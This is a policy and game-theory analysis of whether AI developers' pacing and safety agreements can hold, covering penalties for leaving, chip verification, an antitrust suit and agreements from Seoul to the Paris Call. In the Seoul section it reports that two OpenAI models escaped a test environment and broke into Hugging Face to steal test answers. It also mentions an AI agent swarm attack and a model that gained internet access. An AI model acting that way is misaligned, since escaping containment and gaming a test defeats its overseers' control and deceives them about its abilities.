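Developer 1 loses nothing by doing the audit, so the others need to give it almost nothing, and its ROSE value is 0. Developer 2 gets the whole benefit in half of the orders and developer 3 gets it in the other half, so each has a ROSE value of 1/2. But developers 1 and 2 could leave and share 1, which is more than the 1/2 they get in total under the ROSE value.

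The only stable division gives everything to developer 1, the only indispensable party. A company that supplied a scarce safety service could likewise play its customers off against each other and charge nearly the full value of the service. Developers who found such a division unacceptable would have to choose a fairer one and find another way to stop a pair from leaving.

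## Writing terms that make leaving less profitable

Developers can also keep a division that some group would leave, but reduce what that group would gain by leaving. In the three-developer example, developers 1 and 2 get about 4.33 each under the Nash solution and could get 5 each as a pair. If the agreement lowers each one's payoff from leaving by at least 0.67, neither gains by leaving, and the Nash solution becomes stable.

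A group leaves only if all its members gain, so charging one of the two developers is enough, though the charge then has to be larger. Suppose only developer 2 faces the charge. Developer 1 could persuade it to leave by letting it put about 27% of its effort into option 1. Developer 2 would then get about 5.13 before the charge, so the charge has to be at least 0.8.

### Penalties and the least core

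Suppose payoffs are transferable and every departing group faces the same charge. The least core is the set of divisions that are stable under the smallest charge that makes at least one division stable. For example, if three developers can make 1 together and any pair can make 0.8, an equal split gives each pair only about 0.67, so the smallest charge is about 0.13.

If a stable division already exists, the smallest charge is zero or negative. In the close-pair example it is −0.1, so some division would remain stable even if every group could make 0.1 more by leaving. The nucleolus is always in the least core.

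| Example | Charge per group that protects the Nash solution | Smallest charge that protects some division | Outside money that would also protect some division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers 1 and 2 can make 0.8 of a total of 1 | 0.13 | None | None |
| Every pair can make 0.8 of a total of 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Pairs can make 7, 6 and 5 of a total of 8 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Any three of five developers can produce the whole benefit of 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
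| Research race among three equal firms for a prize of 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In the third row, the Nash solution is an equal split, which gives the strongest pair 5.33 when it could make 7 by leaving. Preventing that takes a penalty of 1.67. If the 8 is divided as (3.67, 2.67, 1.67) instead, each pair would gain only 0.67 by leaving. Developers who can't impose large penalties therefore have a reason to choose a different division from the Nash solution.

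The last column shows how much a government would have to add, on condition that everyone stays, if there were no charge for leaving. A large enough charge is cheaper because nobody leaves, so nobody pays it, whereas the government would have to spend the money.

The charge for the research race is a small share of the prize, but it could be a large sum. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, a departing pair would have to lose about $53 billion. A fine fixed in dollars would deter departures less as the prize grew.

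A penalty for leaving can't make developers sign, because developers 1 and 2 can refuse the agreement, make their own deal and get 5 each without paying anything. It works best if the developers accept it before they know who would benefit from a side deal. Suppose every pair can make 0.8 and each pair is equally likely to form. Without an agreement, a developer has a two-thirds chance of getting 0.4, an expected payoff of about 0.27, so it would rather sign an agreement that gives it 0.33, even with a penalty for leaving. Once two developers know that they are the natural pair, each can expect 0.4 from a side deal and no longer has this reason to sign.

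A company that has left has little reason to pay a penalty, so each developer might place a deposit with a third party when it joins. Secret cheating requires larger penalties than open departure because it may go unnoticed. In the three-developer example, developer 1 can gain about 0.83 in one round by going back to option 1. If the others have a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty has to be at least 1.67.

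### Payments and members-only benefits

Payments can hold a group together if full agreement produces enough to satisfy every smaller group. It does in the three-developer example, where developer 3 has to pay the others a total of at least 2 and can afford up to 4. When every pair can make 0.8, full agreement produces too little for payments to help.

It is safer to pay a developer in instalments as the work gets done, because a developer that received the whole payment at the start could take the money and leave. Giving a developer computing power in return for holding back carries a different risk, because the developer could use it to speed up.

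Access to shared resources can replace money if those who leave lose that access. In the pollution example from Vohra and Ray, a country gains only 0.03 by leaving, so a members-only benefit slightly larger than that would keep it in. In Harstad's treaty model, a country gains 31.5 by leaving a group of ten, so the benefit would have to be larger than that, which is more than three quarters of what membership already provides.

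If the members stopped sharing safety research with a company that was still building powerful systems, they would increase the danger to themselves. They can avoid that problem by withholding computing power or business opportunities instead.

In Kapelko's matchmaker scheme, labs that arrange deals privately to avoid the fee lose access to later deals. Suppose each lab expects one deal per period, gains 7.5 from it and pays a fee of 2. A lab that avoids the fee saves 2 once but loses 5.5 in every later period. Exclusion deters a lab that values each period at least 27% as much as the one before. If labs expect only one deal every ten periods, the figure rises to 78%.

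Kapelko thinks exclusion would work well among a few frontier labs, which can identify violators easily and expect to keep dealing with one another. But the calculation assumes that an excluded lab makes no more deals. Two labs that left together could keep dealing with each other and would lose only their deals with everyone else.

### Entry thresholds

An agreement with an entry threshold binds nobody until enough parties have joined, so no party has to fear being the only one to slow down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling on all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

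In Harstad's model, a high participation threshold can bring every country into a treaty. Suppose a treaty among ten countries takes effect only if all ten join. A country that refuses gets nothing and one that joins gets 40.5, so all ten join. If the threshold is five, only five join. Each member then gets 8 and each outsider gets 20. An outsider that became the sixth member would get only 12.5, so the outsiders stay out.

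However, a high threshold may not be believable. If nine countries have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine can get 32 each by going ahead without it, and the tenth would then get 72. A country that expects the others to lower the threshold therefore does better by holding out.

High thresholds also give some parties a veto. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States had declined to ratify it, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. For AI, a threshold that named the leading developers would make more sense than one that counted signatures, but each named company could then demand large concessions in return for signing.

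An entry threshold doesn't deter later departures unless the agreement also lapses when membership falls too low. With a lapse clause, the contract itself specifies how the remaining members respond to a departure. In the pollution example, the clause would keep every country in, provided that the two left behind didn't immediately sign a new treaty with each other. They would want to sign one, because they do better as a pair than alone.

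Neither kind of threshold stops developers 1 and 2 from leaving in the three-developer example, because they get 5 each from their own deal whether or not the wider agreement takes effect. Thresholds work against free riding, where a developer's gain from leaving depends on the others' restraint.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment lets a developer offer to slow down without doing so alone or signing a joint contract. Anthropic, for example, has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead reports that the company wants several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It also thinks a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

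OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), makes a different conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This would end one rivalry, but it would also combine a leader with a strong follower, and a third developer might feel threatened.

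Safety frameworks, which set out the precautions companies will take as their models become more capable, have included conditions that work in the opposite direction. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

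Such clauses can deter leaving or spread it, depending on why a rival would leave. The two-firm example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a rough guide. When the hazard is 0.9, a firm gains by racing only if its rival keeps pacing, so a clause that guarantees the rival will race in response deters the firm. When the hazard is 0.3, the firm prefers a race even if its rival joins in, so the clause only ensures that both race. When the hazard is 1.2, the firm wouldn't leave a rival that kept pacing, so the clause is unnecessary and could start a race by mistake.

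Mistakes become more likely as more developers adopt such clauses. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance in any year of relaxing its safeguards or wrongly appearing to. If one such event releases everyone, the agreement has about a 23% chance of collapsing within a year.

OpenAI's framework limited this danger. Before relaxing anything, the company would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the developer it was responding to. If every company followed that last rule, the others would all stay more protective than the first one to relax. These limits also weaken the threat, because a company that leaves can expect the others to stay more careful than it is.

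The clauses probably do little to deter a group from leaving, because a pair that leaves to pool its research already expects the remaining developers to compete as hard as they can.

### Checking training runs and chips

Penalties, lapse clauses and conditional promises work only if the developers know who has broken the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees who wrote *Pacing the Frontier* think the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately.

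One method is to put inspectors inside the companies. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators have ongoing access like that of employees. They would check training processes as well as finished models, report incidents and verify that the company keeps its commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. But evaluators at one company can't detect a secret project at another that refuses to admit them.

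Another method is to check the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a secure processor that could prove what the chip had done or which rules it was following. An international body would register chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would watch production and take about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing.

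Such sampling would catch a batch of 1,000 tampered devices about 63% of the time, but a batch of 100 only about 10%. It is therefore better at preventing a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than at preventing model theft, which might need only one compromised device.

Aarne and Petrie use a two-player model to show how faster detection reduces the gain from leaving. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each player. If one player secretly breaks it, the other eventually notices and both race. Let w be the value of winning the race, p the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and v the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

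w × (1 − p) × v < 1.

If a violation is detected immediately, v is close to 50%. The longer it stays hidden, the larger the defector's lead and the higher v becomes. The table shows how high v can go before a developer gains by breaking the agreement.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk is at least 10%, and they think inspections could plausibly keep v below 74%. If winning is worth 2, however, even a small head start can break the agreement at a 10% risk. The speed of detection stops mattering once the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/w, which is 33% when w is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/w, but that does not follow from their inequality. They acknowledge that the model may overstate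 stability because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with hidden capabilities, pacing also fails if a rival takes too long to notice a violation.

Chips could also enforce the rules by blocking forbidden work. This would prevent most violations, but a country that found a way around the controls would gain a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If the chips only report how they are used, countries can respond quickly to a violation, but they can also redirect all their computing power at once into a dangerous race.

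Enforcing the rules brings back the problem of coalitions. The chips would need regular updates and would lock if an update expired, so the system would need a way to extend old updates when negotiations stall. Suppose three blocs control the system and any two can approve an extension. Two blocs could then refuse to extend until the third met their demands. They could also publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices holding the blocs' digital signatures could be programmed not to sign two conflicting updates.

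### The antitrust suit

Terms that hold an agreement together can also make it illegal. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they make a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

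The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, so the same monthly price buys less if the companies slow down together. They don't claim that prices rose, and they concede that the effect has not yet reached the products, because development takes months. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent other subscribers nationwide.

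The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the company did not need to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs use Amodei's statement to show that the companies understood the legal risk and Altman's reply to show intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

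The allegations remain unproven. As of October 3, the companies had not responded and the court had not certified a class. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23.

Felstead, writing before the suit, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause might count as one. The legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed.

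| Design | Legal risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer contracts separately with one auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still holds back the others |
| The developers formally agree to pause together | High, because a court might treat this as a limit on output |
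| A law requires developers to stop at specified danger levels | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but companies may not want to spend years finding out.

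If two of four companies broke an agreement to slow down and pooled their research to go faster, their side deal might carry less legal risk than the original agreement. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures instead of condemning them outright.

A company can admit evaluators or publish its own safety rules without government help. Joint speed limits, collective pauses, and penalties or payments that enforce them need much more legal protection. Felstead's earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A waiver would allow companies to make an agreement but wouldn't stop them from leaving. A statute could both permit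 an agreement and stop the companies it covers from leaving. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits and pacing.

Political support is uncertain. Huamani reports that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

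### Would a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

Hawley fears that the companies would use an exemption to stifle competition. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that heavier regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

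Vohra and Ray's model of a research race gives the critics some support. In it, the full consortium slows research and keeps more of the prize than the firms would if they raced separately. The model includes no danger, so firms can profit from a joint slowdown that makes nobody safer. If companies want to slow down together, or manage to keep an agreement to do so, that is therefore weak evidence that the agreement serves the public.

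Amodei replies that pacing would not stop progress. He says companies would take enough time to make their models safe, outside evaluators would confirm that they had, and the public would have more time to decide how to use the technology. But he also wrote that developers could do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the critics object to this. Felstead accepts that agreements between competitors deserve suspicion, and wants any legal protection to be narrow, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

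Much depends on whether the agreement limits the rate of progress or the level of capability. Suppose the leader's capability is 10 and a follower's is 7. If the agreement lets each advance by 1 a year, the leader stays 3 ahead indefinitely. If it instead forbids anyone to pass 11 until safety research catches up, a follower that advances by 2 a year matches the leader in two years. A cap on capability answers the critics better than a limit on the rate, but it gives the leader more reason to refuse or leave.

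## Applying the test to the agreements AI developers have made

To apply the test to a real agreement, we need to know who has joined, what each member gives up, and what a member or group of members would gain by leaving. We also need to know who checks compliance and how the others would respond to a departure. By early December 2026, AI developers had signed several safety agreements and endorsed the idea of slowing down together, but they had not agreed on how fast to develop AI.

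| Agreement or statement | What the companies promised | What could hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | To set danger thresholds and stop if they can't stay below them | Public pressure |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | To assess, reduce and report serious risks | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
| Anthropic's call for a pause option (June 2026) | Nothing yet | Nothing |
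| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Nothing, since employees signed it and companies did not | Nothing |
| Endorsements of a slower pace (September 12, 2026) | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no speed limit | Public pressure and the evaluators' reports |
| White House accord (September 29, 2026) | Internal controls, outside audits and board reviews | Public pressure and the wish to stay on good terms with the government |
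| Paris Call (November 9, 2026) | Shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts and some outside testing | Public pressure |

### Seoul and the European code

The first promises of this kind date from 2023. The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies that July and eight more in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

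At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each company said it would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The signers included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer.

Under this apparent promise to stop, each company chooses its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has reached it. A company that wants to continue can raise the threshold instead of leaving the agreement. The signers also promised to publish their policies by February 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve companies with such policies that year, and signers without one faced no penalty.

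Anthropic has also retreated from its own earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz. The company said it was responding to a political climate that had come to put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

OpenAI faced a similar question in July 2026, after two of its models escaped from a test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident had crossed it.

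Any signer of the Seoul commitments can loosen its own policy, so no group needs to break away from the agreement. A signer that did this could expect most of the others to keep their policies unchanged, though those with conditional clauses might loosen theirs too.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most binding of these arrangements because it is backed by law. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but if it leaves the code, it must still comply and show this in some other way. The Act applies both to Meta, which refused to sign the code in 2025, and to xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

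Two companies that left the code together and made a side deal would still be bound by the law, just as one that left alone would be, unless they also withdrew from the European market. Companies with few European customers would have the strongest reason to withdraw, and no large Chinese developer was among the signers when the Commission first listed them. A company that left the code but stayed in the market could expect closer attention from the Commission.

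As adopted, the Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is probably more than it would save by skipping the risk assessments. But if the company were worth €1 trillion, that fine would be only 0.15% of its value, so it might not deter a company that expected to win a decisive lead.

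The code also doesn't limit the speed of development. Its signers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable before they go ahead. So even if the code is stable, a pacing agreement might not be.

### Calls for the option to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote the proposal. Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

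Anthropic wanted a joint stop by labs in several countries that could check on one another. It did not offer to stop alone, because it thought this would only change who was in the lead. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and Quartz quotes Anthropic's warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a lab that continued while the others paused could take the lead.

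Anthropic described the coalition it wanted and the departure it feared, but it didn't propose how much each lab should slow down or what each should get in return, so there is no division to test.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on July 28. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to were worried about how the technology was advancing but didn't want a pause.

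Employees can't bind their employers, so nobody can defect from this statement either. However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

The statement gives some evidence about the response assumption. If the signers are right that competitive pressure keeps any lab from slowing down alone, a lab that left a future pacing agreement should expect the others to speed up again.

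### September 12

The most public show of agreement came on one Saturday. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

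Amodei had given two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, and only the first commits anyone now. In that step, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and Huamani and Chan report that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

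This exchange doesn't yet count as an agreement under the coalition test, although the subscribers who brought the antitrust suit regard it as one. Nobody specified how fast each company could go, so nobody could tell whether a company was keeping its word.

Suppose the four companies did agree on a rate, could pay one another, and shared the gain equally. There would then be 14 smaller groups to check. A single company would leave if it could secure more than a quarter of the total gain on its own, two would leave together if they could secure more than half, and three if they could secure more than three quarters.

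The pair with the strongest reason to leave would probably be one that could quickly combine its computing power and research. Anthropic and SpaceXAI already have a commercial tie, because xAI, now part of SpaceX, has been renting computing power to Anthropic. Google designs its own AI chips and can pay for research out of its other businesses, so it needs a partner less than the others do and may have the best chance of gaining by leaving alone. These are guesses about what the companies could do, and there is no sign that any of them plans to leave.

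A departing pair would probably expect the other two to start racing again. The pair might still be better off leaving, as in the research race, where two firms gain by pooling even though the third competes as hard as it can.

By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but the four companies had not announced a common speed limit. Amodei had turned to legislation and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

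### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent auditor should check it again, and a committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

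The accord creates no new legal requirements. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

The original text had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some on December 3, when they met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

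The commitments are worded more weakly at higher levels of the company. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

If a company broke this accord, outsiders could at least see that it had missed a deadline. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, so the other signers may learn little about whether the controls work.

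A company that left the agreement would save the cost of an audit and a few staff. It could expect the other signers to keep their own controls, because those controls mostly protect them from their own models. The government's response might matter more. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. A company that depends on the government's permission to release its next model has a good reason not to antagonize it by leaving.

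The accord is therefore probably stable, but mainly because it requires so little. As in Harstad's account of treaties, an agreement with modest demands can keep its members without solving the free-rider problem.

This could change if the government or the companies added a speed limit. Nvidia would probably have the strongest reason to leave, because it sells the chips that developers buy to race. Meta was not one of the four labs that endorsed a slower pace on September 12, although its chief scientist had signed the employees' statement. If Nvidia and Meta left together, Nvidia could supply the chips Meta needed to catch up. They would gain more if the remaining four kept to the limit than if their departure ended it.

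### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron held talks in October with about 50 participants, including heads of government and leaders of major labs. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

The Paris Call followed on November 9 and remains open for others to join. Its signers accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and smaller ones such as Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, according to Anadolu Ajansı's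 *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

The companies promised to build shutdown mechanisms, share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the document is too weak. Any signer could probably interpret "where appropriate" to suit itself, so it would have little need to leave the agreement.

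Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. If the Paris Call began to require costly restraint, these two would have the strongest reason to leave, because some of their closest rivals have promised nothing. They could expect those rivals to continue as before, and the smaller signers would have no way to punish them for leaving.

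The Paris group also could not set the pace at the frontier by itself, because several of the developers that could build the most advanced system are outside it.

### Restraint without an agreement

OpenAI has slowed down several times without any promise from its rivals. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the September pause in a November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

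No rival could defect during these pauses, because none had promised anything. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume. A competitor that kept working in September gained at most 11 days.

The pauses are better evidence about the disagreement point, the outcome if developers reach no agreement, than about cooperation. If a developer sometimes pauses in its own interest, that outcome is milder than an all-out race. Each developer can then expect more without an agreement, so an agreement adds less.

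OpenAI's 11-day pause doesn't show that it would behave like the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which slows down when the danger is high enough even if its rival keeps racing. OpenAI stopped to fix particular failures, and it may still have planned to move as fast as it could afterward. The pause was also too short to show whether OpenAI would accept a delay of a year.

### The US government

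The US government has held back individual companies but has not organised a joint slowdown. It has restricted particular models, and in early August it agreed with leading companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the meeting and that smaller labs were unhappy with the result. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to show the details only to selected companies. A company outside that group can't easily work out what it would gain or lose by joining.

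Members of Trump's circle also read the September accord differently from Amodei, who called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could take the place of stricter rules, although its text allows for later laws.

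Anthropic has asked for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every sufficiently large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. The main difference between such a law and the agreements American companies have signed so far is that two of these companies couldn't escape the law by making a private deal. But the law wouldn't cover a foreign developer unless that developer wanted American customers.

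### Chinese developers and the American lead

Chinese developers signed neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call. Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having the same change of heart as the American labs in September, but quotes no Chinese developer, so this is an American view of their position. Zhipu signed in Seoul, so at least one Chinese company was willing to make a voluntary promise when it required little of the company.

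Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. We can calculate the limit by measuring capability in months of progress at the original speed. Suppose American developers are 8 months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers advance at the original speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 16 months. By then the Americans have made 8 months of progress instead of 16, so slowing down has gained them 8 months for safety work.

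If they slowed to three quarters of the old speed, the gap would take 32 months to close, but the delay would again be 8 months. Under these assumptions, pacing without China can gain exactly as much time as the original lead. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which would require either a lead that long or some restraint by China.

Chinese developers might slow down without agreeing to, for instance if some of their progress comes from learning from American models. If their speed fell to 80% of the old American speed, the same half-speed policy would gain about 13 months.

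Amodei discusses three agreements with China, ordered from easiest to hardest, and how much a country would gain by leaving each one helps explain the order. A country would gain little by withdrawing from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, since the weapons would endanger it too. It would gain more by leaving an agreement to test models before release, because it could release its own models sooner. It could gain a great deal by breaking a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

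Amodei argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage even under this last agreement, because progress would only slow from extremely fast to somewhat fast. That is true while both sides keep to the limit, but a side that broke it could gain a large lead, especially if the other took months to notice.

The US and Chinese governments have made a smaller start. Amodei's November essay mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither country would gain much by withdrawing, because each can decide what to report.

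### Shared interest or cheap talk

One view is that these statements reveal a real common interest. The companies are bitter rivals, and their leaders did not have to endorse a competitor's plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that people should take such strong agreement across the industry seriously as a warning. Musk's endorsement is perhaps the most informative, since he had refused to join earlier appeals.

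The other view is that the companies gave up nothing by making these statements. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was either a bid for regulations that would favour them or an election-season trick. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have endorsed safety because it was their only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced many new products designed to make AI more independent.

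RAND's model, in which two countries each choose to race or hold back, helps to judge these arguments. Even when a catastrophe would be bad enough to make the race a coordination game, a country that secretly plans to accelerate would want its rival to hold back, because its payoff would then be 46 instead of the 30 it would get if both raced. A country would therefore endorse pacing whether or not it intended to hold back itself.

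But words can still help in a coordination game, because a country that comes to trust its rival prefers to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race anyway. How much the September endorsements help therefore depends on how dangerous the companies really believe a race would be.

The model also shows that Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 14 instead of 30. Even a country that badly wanted a joint slowdown would refuse to start alone if it expected its rival to race. A better test is whether companies take small steps that others can match, such as OpenAI's promise to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators.

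Actions that require a sacrifice would be stronger evidence than statements, but the size of the sacrifice is often hard to judge. OpenAI postponed its public offering, saying it first wanted to be able to make confident decisions about safety. At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay didn't leave it short of money.

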